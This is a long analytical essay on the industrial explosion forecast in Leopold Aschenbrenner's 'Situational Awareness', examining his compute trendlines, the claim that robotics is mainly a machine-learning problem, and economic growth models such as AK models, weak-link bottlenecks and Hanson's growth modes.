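# The industrial explosion in Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and when it would begin

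## The essay and the steps that lead to robots

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a book-length essay about the future of artificial intelligence and its effect on the balance of power between countries. Aschenbrenner predicts that AI systems will soon match expert human researchers and then improve AI much faster than people can, and that the resulting systems will work out how to make capable robots. Robots would take over factory labour, and the factories would produce more robots and more factories. He calls this last stage an industrial explosion.

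The essay came out in June 2024. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, put it at 50,000 words, five chapters and 165 pages. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until shortly before, on its Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He lists his sources as "publicly-available information, my own ideas, general field-knowledge, or SF-gossip", and Axios warned that he relies on a good deal of speculation and projection. Some of the essay rests on published trend data, but much of it is the judgement of one well-connected person.

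He also has a financial interest in the subject. Axios described him that month as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI (artificial general intelligence), though the firm, also called Situational Awareness, gives September 2024 as its founding date. Fortune (2026) lists Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, among its first backers. The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*, a profile from July 2026, reports that the fund gained 270 per cent for the year through May, but that a fall in AI stocks then forced it to sell most of its public holdings, many of them to the hedge fund Citadel. By November it still managed more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in the AI developer Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which relayed a Financial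 Times report.

Aschenbrenner's interest as an investor already shows in the essay. At the end of the chapter on computing clusters, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he leaves the consequences for the shares of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and TSMC, the leading manufacturer, "as an exercise for the reader", and hints that the market has not caught up. He profits when other investors accept his arguments. This doesn't make the arguments worse, but it is a reason to check his numbers.

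### From trendlines to AGI

Aschenbrenner's argument starts in the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, where he measures growth in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a tenfold increase, two OOMs are a hundredfold increase, and half an OOM is roughly a tripling. By his count, the computing power used to train the leading AI models has grown by about half an OOM a year. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less computing a newer method needs for the same result, has also grown by about half an OOM a year. He adds the two and calls the sum effective compute.

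Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He compares the change in ability to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. For the four years after GPT-4 he projects another 3 to 6 OOMs, with a best guess of about 5, or a hundred-thousandfold. That guess is slightly above trend, because half an OOM a year from each source gives 4 OOMs in four years. The fifth would need an additional source, such as a training cluster costing $100 billion or more. He calls a cluster of that size plausible and one costing tens of billions very likely.

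He also adds "unhobbling", his word for removing limitations that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers was one such gain. He expects others from models that can operate a computer and work on a single project for weeks. He concedes that these gains are hard to measure in OOMs, but they are important to his argument because they would turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague.

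He concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". By AGI he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is narrower than many definitions. In the same chapter he makes the much bigger claim that such systems will automate basically every job that people can do remotely, but the later steps of his argument depend only on the smaller claim. His definition doesn't include robots, and he says robotics might take longer.

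The trendlines measure what goes into a model, so the claim that 5 more OOMs will produce a competent AI researcher is an inference from the school-age comparison, which Aschenbrenner himself calls highly imperfect. He acknowledges that the forecast could fail if the labs run out of internet text to train on before they find a substitute, or if unhobbling stalls and leaves the world with "expert chatbots".

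### Why AI research comes first

In the second chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that AI could start sweeping change by automating a single job, AI research. He largely accepts that other work looks much harder to automate, since robots are clumsy and biology needs laboratories and human trials, but he says these difficulties don't matter yet.

That job is AI research. Aschenbrenner describes a researcher who reads the machine-learning literature, thinks of new questions, writes and runs experiments, interprets the results and starts again. All of this happens on a computer and requires no physical work. He adds that the people who build AI systems know this job better than any other, so they will find it easier to train models for it, and that they have a strong commercial motive to do so.

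Economists have a well-known reason to doubt that automation produces sudden leaps. If machines take over 70 per cent of some activity, the remaining 30 per cent soon limits the pace. Aschenbrenner, who did economic research before he worked on AI, thinks this model is right for the economy as a whole. But he argues that machines could take over all of one small part of it, AI research, while people still did other jobs, such as cutting hair.

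Aschenbrenner opens the chapter with a quotation from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who made the original version of the argument in 1965. Good imagined a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". Aschenbrenner uses the phrase for the rapid AI progress that results when AI systems do AI research. His version is easier to reach than Good's because the AI has to master only AI research, not every intellectual activity.

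### A decade of research in a year

Aschenbrenner uses prices to estimate how many automated AI researchers there could be. He supposes a stock of chips equivalent to tens of millions of Nvidia's A100s, each renting for about $1 an hour. At the price OpenAI then charged for GPT-4 Turbo, $1 bought about 33,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the whole stock could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He guesses that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips would match somewhat under 200 million people. He rounds up to 200 million, sets aside half the chips for experiments, and arrives at 100 million researchers working day and night, compared with a few hundred people at a leading lab.

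Aschenbrenner assumes that a model good enough to replace a researcher will cost about as much per token as GPT-4 Turbo did. He has some support for this, since GPT-4 cost about as much at release as the much weaker GPT-3 did. His guess about how fast humans think is very rough. But even if the total is ten times too high, 10 million researchers is still far more than a few hundred, and he says the exact figures don't matter much.

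Aschenbrenner claims that the extra researchers, a roughly millionfold increase in research effort, would speed up algorithmic progress about tenfold. At half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, ten years of progress comes to 5 OOMs, so a tenfold speed-up would deliver that in one year. That would be a jump beyond AGI as large as the one he expects from GPT-4 to AGI.

Aschenbrenner discusses several reasons why the tenfold speed-up might not happen, and he takes the shortage of computing power most seriously. Research needs experiments that run on chips, and automated researchers would have no more chips for them than human researchers have. His friend James Bradbury gave him an argument he found hard to dismiss, that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning yet contribute little to the leading models, presumably because they lack the computing power. Aschenbrenner replies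 that few academics worked on language models until recently, and that those who did lacked the labs' accumulated know-how. He also thinks that careful automated researchers would waste far less computing power. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well would cut the computing power used on most projects by a factor of three to ten. That is informal testimony about human projects, and the tenfold speed-up depends a lot on whether automated researchers could make similar savings.

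Another worry is that ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner roughly estimates that algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years, while the number of people doing the relevant work at a given lab grew perhaps tenfold. If AI systems did the work, a hundredfold efficiency gain would let the same chips run 100 times as many researchers, and the next hundredfold gain would need only ten times as many. Each gain would therefore supply more researchers than the next one required. The headcount figures are guesses, as he says, and the conclusion could reverse if they are far off. Even if progress does eventually run down, he argues, a one-off millionfold rise in research effort should produce several orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

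Aschenbrenner thinks the jump from AGI to superintelligence could plausibly take a year or less, and he treats a few years as the slow case. It could be delayed if the last few parts of an AI researcher's job stay hard to automate for a while, because human researchers would still limit the pace.

In the essay, this process ends in superintelligence, by which Aschenbrenner means AI far more capable than the best humans across domains. The difference would be partly in quantity, with billions of copies thinking much faster than people do, and partly in quality. His example of quality is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and in one game played a move that no human would have chosen. He expects superintelligence to go beyond human thinking in this way in most fields at once.

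### From the computer to the factory

Aschenbrenner expects that once superintelligence exists, fast progress will spread beyond AI research in roughly the following order. AI systems would first learn to do any office and other mental work they could not yet do. Then they would solve robotics, which he regards as mostly a software problem that would cause a few years' delay at most. AI would take over managing factories from humans, at first directing human workers and later using only robots. Meanwhile, billions of automated scientists and engineers would do a century of research in years. Robot labour and new technology together would cause the industrial explosion.

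New weapons come near the end of his list, but he doesn't treat robots as necessary for military power. A superintelligence that existed only on computers might be able to disable an enemy's forces by hacking them.

Aschenbrenner needs a different argument for factories than for AI research. The economists' objection didn't apply to AI research because it was one small, wholly digital job. Manufacturing is a large part of the economy, and it involves parts, tools, buildings, and tests that run no faster than physics allows. Any step that robots can't do would hold back the rest, just as the last 30 per cent does in the economists' model. So he could be right about the intelligence explosion and still be wrong about how soon the industrial one follows. His estimate of a few years' delay allows for part of this, since it includes testing in the physical world and building the first robots before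 robots can build factories.

### Industrial mobilization and industrial explosion

Even AI research depends on physical work, because somebody has to build the computers. Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter to this work, which he calls industrial mobilization. In it, people use existing techniques to build the data centres, chip factories and power plants that he expects in the 2020s.

The chapter on clusters estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the equivalent of about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, in a cluster that cost around $500 million and drew about 10 megawatts. A cluster 10,000 times bigger would cost more than $1 trillion and draw 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of what the United States generates. Aschenbrenner thinks gas could supply that power. It would take some $100 billion of power plants and about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in under a year. TSMC would have to build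 dozens of new chip plants at about $20 billion each. The obstacles he names, such as permits and utility regulation, are familiar to developers. He cites the British railway boom of the 1840s as a precedent, when private investment over the decade added up to about 40 per cent of the country's GDP.

In "Situational Awareness", the industrial explosion starts only after AI has solved robotics, with robots supplying the labour. A human workforce grows slowly, so a building boom eventually runs short of workers, whereas robots that build robots would keep adding to the workforce. Aschenbrenner describes "self-replicating robot factories quickly covering all of the Nevada desert".

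The two are easy to confuse, partly because his terms for them are similar. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on competition with China, "industrial mobilization" refers to the 100 gigawatts of power that he thinks China might build faster than the United States, while "industrial and economic explosion" refers to what follows when robots do the work. He also mentions Nevada in connection with both. In the essay's introduction, solar farms there power the chips of the 2020s.

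The mobilization feeds the explosion, because the automated researchers need chips to run on, but Aschenbrenner doesn't think one depends entirely on the other. He thinks a cluster costing about $100 billion or less will likely be enough for AGI, and that the trillion-dollar one might be for superintelligence. Companies could also build every cluster on his list and still have no robot that can assemble another robot. Heavy spending on data centres therefore supports his forecast of the mobilization but doesn't show whether the robot factories will follow. His own fund has mostly bet on the mobilization. The Straits Times lists chip and memory makers, cloud providers and power companies among the fund's investments, plus stakes in Anthropic and the chip start-up MatX, but no robot makers.

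## The argument that robotics is mainly a machine-learning problem

The industrial explosion depends on robots that can do factory work, and robots have improved much more slowly than chatbots. Sceptics conclude that even very capable AI would change little outside the computer for a long time. Aschenbrenner takes up this objection in a short passage near the end of his second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*. He writes that he "used to be sympathetic" to it and has since "become convinced robots will not be a barrier". His reasons, put in order, come to five claims:

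1. Robot hardware is well on its way to being solved.
2. What still keeps robots from working well is mostly a problem of machine-learning algorithms.
3. Language models could start by learning from the whole internet. Robots have no dataset of similar size that records physical actions, so they need cleverer methods. A developer might begin with a multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, and then add artificially generated data, practice in simulation, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.
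4. Many people are already working on this and may succeed before AGI arrives.
5. If they don't, hundreds of millions of automated researchers very likely will.

These claims are his grounds for expecting a few years' delay at most.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about automated researchers. If that claim is true, it hardly matters whether people solve robotics first, and the clumsiness of present robots is no evidence against Aschenbrenner's view. The other claims are needed to show that robotics is the sort of problem a huge number of researchers could solve while working at computers.

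### What a remote-controlled robot proves

Aschenbrenner gives no figures for the claim that hardware is nearly solved. The best support for it comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a Sequoia Capital interview with Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, one of them said that a teleoperated robot could clean an entire house more than a decade ago. The hardware could do useful work under human control, so the missing part must have been the intelligence.

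This is a good argument because it keeps the hardware fixed and changes only the controller. Physical Intelligence has a commercial stake in the argument, since its founders set up the company to work on that bottleneck, but the reasoning doesn't depend on trusting them.

But teleoperation shows only that the hardware was good enough for better software to be worth having. Aschenbrenner needs the stronger claim that software is all a robot factory lacks. A patient human operator can make up for a robot's poor sense of touch by looking closely and trying again. Cleaning one house is also little evidence of whether a machine is fast, cheap and durable enough for a production line, which is a question of manufacturing and reliability.

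### Research that needs the physical world

Aschenbrenner started with AI research because it happens entirely on a computer. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the day he released the essay, he added that AI research has "lots of clear metrics", which makes it easier to train a model for the job.

Aschenbrenner doesn't contradict himself when he later predicts that automated researchers will solve robotics, because by then he expects them to be far more capable than any human. But neither of his reasons for thinking AI research is easy applies to robotics, so his prediction has to rest on the researchers' intelligence and numbers.

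Some robotics research is as virtual as any other machine learning, because a researcher can train a neural network on recorded data or in a simulator. But testing whether the robot can then pick up a wet glass requires a physical robot. The blog post *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)* (2024), published three months before the essay, lists several problems of this kind. Simulators aren't accurate enough to model many real situations. Robots meant to improve through their own experience need a way to collect it in the real world. A robot's performance is also hard to score, and developers can't optimise well for something they can't measure. These conditions are nearly the opposite of those that Aschenbrenner thinks make AI research easy. The post nonetheless calls all of these problems "tough, but solvable", which is roughly his own view.

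Aschenbrenner expects a shortage of chips to limit how much automated researchers speed up AI research. Physical trials would be scarce in the same way in robotics, so the comparison helps to show how much physical testing might matter. He gives several reasons why automated researchers would get more out of limited chips, and some apply to robots better than others.

Careful checking before each experiment would help in both fields, since a bug in the code wastes robot time just as it wastes computing time. Small experiments are harder to carry over to robotics. AI researchers often test an idea on a small model and extrapolate to a large one. Aschenbrenner points out that the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed only eight chips for a few days. The nearest equivalent in robotics is a trial in a simulator, but extrapolating from a simulated world to the real one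 introduces errors.

The feedback he expects from efficiency gains hardly carries over to robotics. In AI research, a method that needs a tenth of the computing power allows ten times as many experiments. A better algorithm might reduce the number of trials a robot needs, but it doesn't make a gripper close faster or a motor wear out sooner under test. Beyond a certain point, a laboratory that wants more trials has to get more robots.

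Aschenbrenner concedes part of this. He lists physical testing among the causes of delay and calls it "fundamentally slower than testing in simulation". In a footnote he adds that superintelligent systems would do as much research as possible in simulation. His examples are AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and "digital twins", manufacturers' software models of their factories. In the interview he was more tentative, and said that the fast scenarios are those where simulation can replace much of the physical work.

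Aschenbrenner admits that physical testing will slow robotics down, and relies on simulation to keep the slowdown short. He doesn't estimate how many physical trials it would take to make a robot good at factory work, or how many could run at once. Without at least a rough idea of those numbers, "a few years" is a guess, though it may well be right.

### Algorithms or data

Aschenbrenner's case for calling robotics an algorithms problem is odd, because his evidence is about data and could equally support calling it a data problem. He says language models got ahead because they had the internet to learn from and robots had nothing like it. In his interview with Patel, he said that this early training on huge amounts of text is "the difference to robotics".

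The choice of word matters because automated researchers would be much better at supplying algorithms than data. If an undiscovered learning method would let a robot pick up new skills from a few hours of practice, a hundred million excellent researchers might find it quickly. But suppose that reliable manual skill takes an enormous record of contact with real objects, whatever the method. The same researchers could design an excellent programme for collecting the data, but they would then have to wait while physical machines carried it out. The truth is probably in between, with better methods cutting the data needed by a large factor that no one knows in advance.

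Aschenbrenner has a general reason to expect good methods to make up for scarce data, which he gives in the essay's first chapter when he discusses the shortage of internet text for language models. He compares their training to skimming a dense mathematics textbook. He says a student learns far more from the same book by reading a few pages, thinking about them and trying the exercises until one comes out right, and he expects AI companies to find ways for models to study like that. As evidence that models can learn from very little, he cites Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a textbook and a dictionary supplied in its input.

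The comparison is reasonable, but both examples depend on things a robot may not have. The student doing exercises needs to know whether an answer is right. That is easy to check in mathematics, but a robot handling a new object often needs another physical trial to find out. Gemini could learn Kalamang from so little material because it had already learned a great deal about other languages.

He also uses AlphaGo as an example of a system going beyond its original data. It learned from human games, then got much better by playing against itself. A computer can represent the rules of Go perfectly, so every practice game was a real game. But a simulated kitchen is only an approximation, and a robot that practises there can learn habits that fail in a real one. *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)* makes the related point that language models can't yet reason well enough to work out the answers in robotics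 the way AlphaGo could in Go.

Aschenbrenner's answer to a question from Patel counts against treating data as a minor obstacle. Patel asked him to imagine that the internet held a thousand times less text. Under the scaling rule that Aschenbrenner uses, a developer should increase a model's size and its training data together, and the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to their product. With a thousand times less data, the model would therefore be a thousand times smaller, and the computing power worth using to train it would fall by a factor of a million. He thought that progress would then have stalled at "something barely better than GPT-2", which he compares to a preschooler.

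He added that a model at preschool or elementary-school level can't teach itself, but one like GPT-4 may be able to start. With a tenth as much text, he would be less sure of success, though he thought it might still work. On this view, the clever methods need a base of ordinary data before they work, and a field short of data may not have enough.

The obvious reply is that robots can start from a pretrained model. A multimodal model has learned from the internet what a cup is, where cups usually stand and that they break, so a robot that starts from it has less to learn. Aschenbrenner recommends this in the essay, although in the interview he said that robot developers have to "start right away with RL self-play", as if they had no such model to start from. The two statements suggest different amounts of difficulty. Text and images contain a lot of information about objects but very little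 about how hard to squeeze them, so much depends on how well what a model learns from the internet carries over to movement. Robot developers disagree about that, and their results since 2024 are better evidence than an analogy with language.

Patel had a more general doubt about this kind of reasoning. He said he could see why training on internet text worked so well, but that there were only stories about why the methods meant to come after it ought to work in principle. He was talking about language models, and some of those methods have since done well there. The objection is stronger for robots, because the methods that worked for language models could start from a model already trained on internet text.

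### Human hands before robot hands

Aschenbrenner thinks factories can start to change without waiting for any of this, and he expects the change to come in three stages. At first people run the factories, as they do now. Then AI systems direct the work while people supply the physical labour. Finally, swarms of robots run them completely.

In the middle stage, he told Patel, workers would wear smart glasses and earphones, and an AI system would tell them what to do, which would turn almost anyone into a skilled technician. His example was American chip factories, where he thinks the main shortage is of skilled workers. This stage requires only AI that can see, talk and reason, so it could begin as soon as superintelligence exists, or sooner. He expected it to last "a very brief period" before robots arrived.

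Having AI direct people's work would raise the output of a country's existing workers without adding to their number, so it couldn't produce the industrial explosion on its own. But it would fill a gap in Aschenbrenner's argument. He told Patel that robots are important because research in many other fields requires someone to try things in the physical world. Robotics research has the same need, before good robots exist to meet it. Human workers under AI direction could set up trials, reset the equipment, repair what breaks and assemble the first machines. Cameras on their glasses might also help supply the data by recording skilled hands at work, though Aschenbrenner doesn't suggest this.

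If so, the length of the middle stage depends on how fast people can do these jobs. Aschenbrenner's hundred million researchers would have many experiments to run and a limited number of people to carry them out.

### Three sources of delay

Aschenbrenner gives three reasons why robots might take a few years longer than purely digital AI. Researchers would have to solve the learning problem and test robots in the physical world, and companies would have to build the first robots in quantity before robots could build factories.

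Only the learning problem is clearly a machine-learning problem. More and better AI researchers would directly speed up work on it, if it really is a matter of algorithms. They would speed up physical testing somewhat, by choosing trials well and moving many of them into simulation. They would do much less to speed up the first production run, which needs parts, tools and assembly plants. For comparison, a speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* points out that Waymo basically has working self-driving technology but will still need years to reach most of the taxi market.

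In his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner writes, "As we solve robotics, labor will become fully automated". This leaves out the step of building the robots. Solving robotics would produce a trained model and a working design, but full automation also requires enough robots to replace the workforce, and human workers would have to make the first ones.

The total delay also depends on how much the three kinds of work overlap. Companies might build many mediocre robots early and sell them for simple jobs. Those robots would collect data and serve as test machines, and the factories that made them could later make better ones, so all three would go on at once. Or investors might refuse to pay for large factories until a robot had proved itself, and then each kind of work would have to wait for the one before it. Aschenbrenner gives one figure for the total delay and doesn't say which of these he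 has in mind.

*Situational Awareness Summarized* criticizes a similar figure elsewhere in the chapter, the few years that Aschenbrenner allows for the last hard parts of an AI researcher's job. It says there is no real argument for the figure and calls it more of a "gut-level guess". The estimate for robots has the same weakness, and it has to cover physical work as well.

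## Why robot factories would speed up growth, and by how much

Aschenbrenner expects robots, whenever they arrive, to remove the labour limit that keeps factories from multiplying today. In a footnote to the second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines a "factorio-world", named after a video game about building factories, in which factories build more factories until they cover the planet. This can't happen now, he says, because a country can keep adding factories and tools but has a fixed labour force to run them. If robots and AI systems did all the work, the labour force could grow as fast as the factories.

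### Growth with and without robots

Economists often describe production with this formula:

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Y is a year's output, K is capital (factories, machines and tools), and L is labour. A measures how productively the economy uses capital and labour. The exponent a, which is between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to more capital.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments for and against very fast growth, sets the exponent on labour at 0.7, so a, the exponent on capital, is 0.3. With a fixed labour force, doubling the capital then raises output by only 23 per cent, and doubling the output takes about ten times the capital. As the number of machines grows, more of them wear out each year, until replacing them uses up all the investment. Growth then stops unless technology improves or the labour force grows.

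Now suppose that robots do all the work and that factories make the robots. Investment can then expand labour as well as capital. Doubling both doubles output, so the diminishing returns disappear and the formula becomes simpler:

Y = B K

K now includes the robots, and B is the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. Economists call this an AK model. If a country reinvests a share s of its output, it adds s × B × K of new capital each year. If a fraction d of the existing capital wears out, it loses d × K. Dividing the difference by K gives the growth rate:

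growth = s × B − d

If a country reinvests 40 per cent of its output, gets 50 cents of output a year from each dollar of capital, and loses 5 per cent of its capital to wear each year, its economy grows at 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 15 per cent a year, and doubles in about five years. To grow at 30 per cent with the same rates of reinvestment and wear, it would need 87.5 cents of output a year from each dollar of capital.

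These are generous assumptions. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a 2026 draft paper by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti, uses an investment rate of 20 per cent, wear of 5 per cent a year, and capital worth 2.5 years of output, so each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year. With those values the formula gives growth of 3 per cent, about the economy's current rate. So robots could let an economy grow without more workers and still not make it grow faster. Faster growth requires people to save more, or machines to produce more for what they cost.

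Erdil and Besiroglu expect machines to produce much more because they estimate that the computing needed to match one worker might cost about $15,000. At that price, their version of the model reaches 30 per cent growth with a saving rate of only 20 per cent, which implies about $1.50 of output per dollar of capital. But they leave out the cost of robots, and they mention that an industrial system for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000. Adding that amount to the cost of replacing each worker would cut growth in their model from 30 per cent to about 7 per cent, before allowing for wear. That is too pessimistic, since many jobs need no robot, one robot could work several shifts, and prices should fall as production rises. Still, the price of a capable robot affects the result at least as much as the price of computing.

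Better technology would have to supply the rest. In the 15 per cent example, output per dollar of capital would have to rise by three-quarters to bring growth to 30 per cent. The rise itself would also add to growth, because the same machines would produce more each year. If output per dollar of capital improved by 10 per cent a year, growth in total output would start at roughly 25 per cent a year and pass 30 per cent in two or three years.

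Ten per cent is a high rate of improvement for machines across a whole economy. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at about that rate in the computer industry, but at closer to 4 per cent in private business in general. Aschenbrenner would answer that he expects automated scientists to do a century's worth of research within a few years. His growth forecast therefore depends on the research boom as well as the robots.

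### How far apart the essay's figures are

Aschenbrenner writes in the second chapter that growth could reach "30%/year and beyond, quite possibly multiple doublings a year". In his later chapter on competition with China, he writes of growth of tens of per cent a year. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* reports that output per person in the most advanced countries has grown about 2 per cent a year since 1900, and calls growth above 30 per cent "explosive".

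| Growth rate | Time to double | Size of the economy after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 1.1 times larger |
| 10% a year, the low end of "tens of per cent" | 7.3 years | 1.6 times larger |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 3.7 times larger |
| 90% a year, the high end of "tens of per cent" | 1.1 years | 25 times larger |
| Two doublings a year (300%) | 6 months | about 1,000 times larger |

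If 40 per cent of output is saved and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, doubling twice a year would require each dollar of capital to produce about $3.60 a year, seven times as much as in the 15 per cent example. Aschenbrenner says his figures follow "fairly straightforwardly" from economists' models of growth. The models support the claim that growth would speed up if machines could replace all labour. But how much it would speed up depends mostly on what a robot costs and how much it can make, and nobody has measured either because such factories don't exist yet.

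### Past jumps in the growth rate

Aschenbrenner also argues from history, using a table in the chapter that divides the past into four growth modes, periods when the world economy grew at a roughly steady rate. The economy doubled every 230,000 years under hunting, every 860 years under farming, every 58 years in an age of "science and commerce" that began in 1730, and every 15 years under industry from 1903. He adds a last row for superintelligence, dated 2030, with question marks for the doubling time.

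The figures for the past come from the economist Robin Hanson, who fitted the sum of four exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). In the May 2000 revision, he labels the curve that doubles every 58 years "??" and finds it hard to interpret. It seems to be included mainly because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for the other curves to match.

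Hanson prefers a different model with only three modes that allows gradual transitions between them. It fits slightly better, but its industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years instead of 15. The number of past jumps and the speed of the latest mode therefore depend on which curves he fits.

To estimate how fast the economy would grow in a future mode, Hanson assumes that the next jump will resemble one of the earlier ones. His four-mode model gives possible doubling times from about 18 days to four years, and his three-mode model gives about one to two weeks. Aschenbrenner's forecast of 30 per cent growth a year is near the slow end of this range. But so wide a range is a weak test of his forecast, and it is based on only three or four examples, one of which is the growth of animal brains before humans existed. The same method also gives several dates for the next jump, including 1963,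 1976, 1996, 2032 and some later years.

Hanson checked his models against history by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-mode model then predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the next century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The three-mode model he prefers predicted 22-fold. These results are respectable, but the industrial revolution was well under way by 1900, so the test shows only that such a model can project a change that has already begun. In a later abstract, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time in days.

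Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that modern growth could be the result of continuous acceleration rather than a separate mode. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines a version of that idea in which the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy until the twentieth century. Separate modes and continuous acceleration both make permanent 2 per cent growth seem less inevitable, but neither explains why robots would cause the next change.

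In Hanson's separate model of machine intelligence, growth rises from 4.3 per cent a year to 45 per cent, with output doubling every 18 months, according to a comment on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The increase comes from machines replacing labour, the mechanism in Aschenbrenner's footnote, and the estimate supports Aschenbrenner's figures better than the table does.

### When some tasks still need people

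The formula Y = B K assumes that machines do everything, but economists object that any tasks left to people, called weak links by Jones and Tonetti, will hold back the rest. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. They set it at 0.3, and at any value below 1, even unlimited output from some tasks leaves total output limited by the others.

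To estimate the size of the effect, they suppose that AI does the cognitive half of all paid work infinitely well. That work accounts for about a third of GDP. If nothing else changed, GDP would rise once, by 18 per cent. This supports part of Aschenbrenner's account, because it suggests that AI confined to computers couldn't cause an industrial explosion just by doing office work. It would have to make inventions that raised physical production, or control robots.

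Robots might not make growth explode if people still had to do some tasks. If machines took over 95 per cent of all tasks and did them infinitely well, output in the model would rise to about 3.6 times its earlier level. Growth would then slow until it matched the rate at which people get better at the last 5 per cent, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a per cent a year. If machines also took over those tasks, growth would explode.

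Erdil and Besiroglu reach much larger numbers from a similar model. If 10 per cent of tasks stay with people and the elasticity is 0.5, the calculation that Jones and Tonetti use gives a tenfold rise in output. Erdil and Besiroglu get a hundredfold rise because they assume that all the workers and equipment freed by automation move to the remaining tasks, which then get ten times as much of both. A hundredfold rise within a decade or two would be explosive growth even if growth then stopped. But if a quarter of tasks stayed with people and the elasticity were about a third, the rise would be only eightfold, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could plausibly prevent explosive growth.

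Aschenbrenner's argument that AI research is one small job doesn't apply to factories. He concedes that lawyers, doctors and nannies may remain human, by law or by choice, and that this would slow GDP growth. He still expects an industrial explosion wherever people remove the barriers to automation, and he thinks competition between countries might force them to remove those barriers in military production.

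Jones and Tonetti mention caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building as jobs that people may keep for decades. People could keep the first job without slowing the robot factories, because making a robot doesn't require a carer. But the factories do need electricians. For Aschenbrenner's argument to work, machines must be able to do every essential step between the mine and the finished robot, including repairs and construction. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues formally that people keep some of the work, even with unlimited computing power, if a single essential physical task is impossible to automate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that there may be a shortage of people able to check the machines' work.

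### How soon the last tasks might go

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that automating intelligence could well speed up growth, but expects weak links to delay the large gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) presents Jones's essay as a strong case for small effects in the medium term.

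Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has in private business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth is close to 10 per cent in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model no longer describes reality by that point, but its results for earlier years are informative. Even in the fast case, growth in 2040 is only at the bottom of the tens of per cent that Aschenbrenner predicts, about ten years after he thinks superintelligence would arrive.

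The simulations base their pace of automation on the past pace, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT which tasks people had automated and when. They call this measurement "heroic". In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that automation will happen earlier than the model allows, and expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) also attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

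If AI research goes as Aschenbrenner predicts, the history of the computer industry is a poor guide to how fast office work would change, though it may be a better guide for physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu find it plausible that automation could be slow because general-purpose robots prove very hard to build, and they regard this as one of the more compelling objections to the prediction of explosive growth. They still think slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and consider delays of 30 to 40 years about the slowest case.

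The economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast is much lower. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives it as at most 0.66 per cent extra productivity in total over ten years. It matters less here because he assumes that hard-to-learn tasks will strongly resist automation, so he is forecasting the effects of much weaker AI than Aschenbrenner describes.

### Land, energy and permission

In his footnote, Aschenbrenner treats labour as the only thing that limits factories, but they also need land, energy and materials. If these run short, doubling machines would less than double output, and the AK model would no longer hold. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls the model notorious for this sensitivity, because even slightly diminishing returns eventually slow growth.

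Erdil and Besiroglu answer that a bigger economy also does more research, which can offset the shortage. They estimate that growth could still explode even if doubling all the machines raised output by only about 60 per cent, provided that AI does the research too. They also conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold with no gain in efficiency, because the sunlight reaching the earth carries about a thousand times the energy that people use, and people have built on only about 1.5 per cent of the habitable land.

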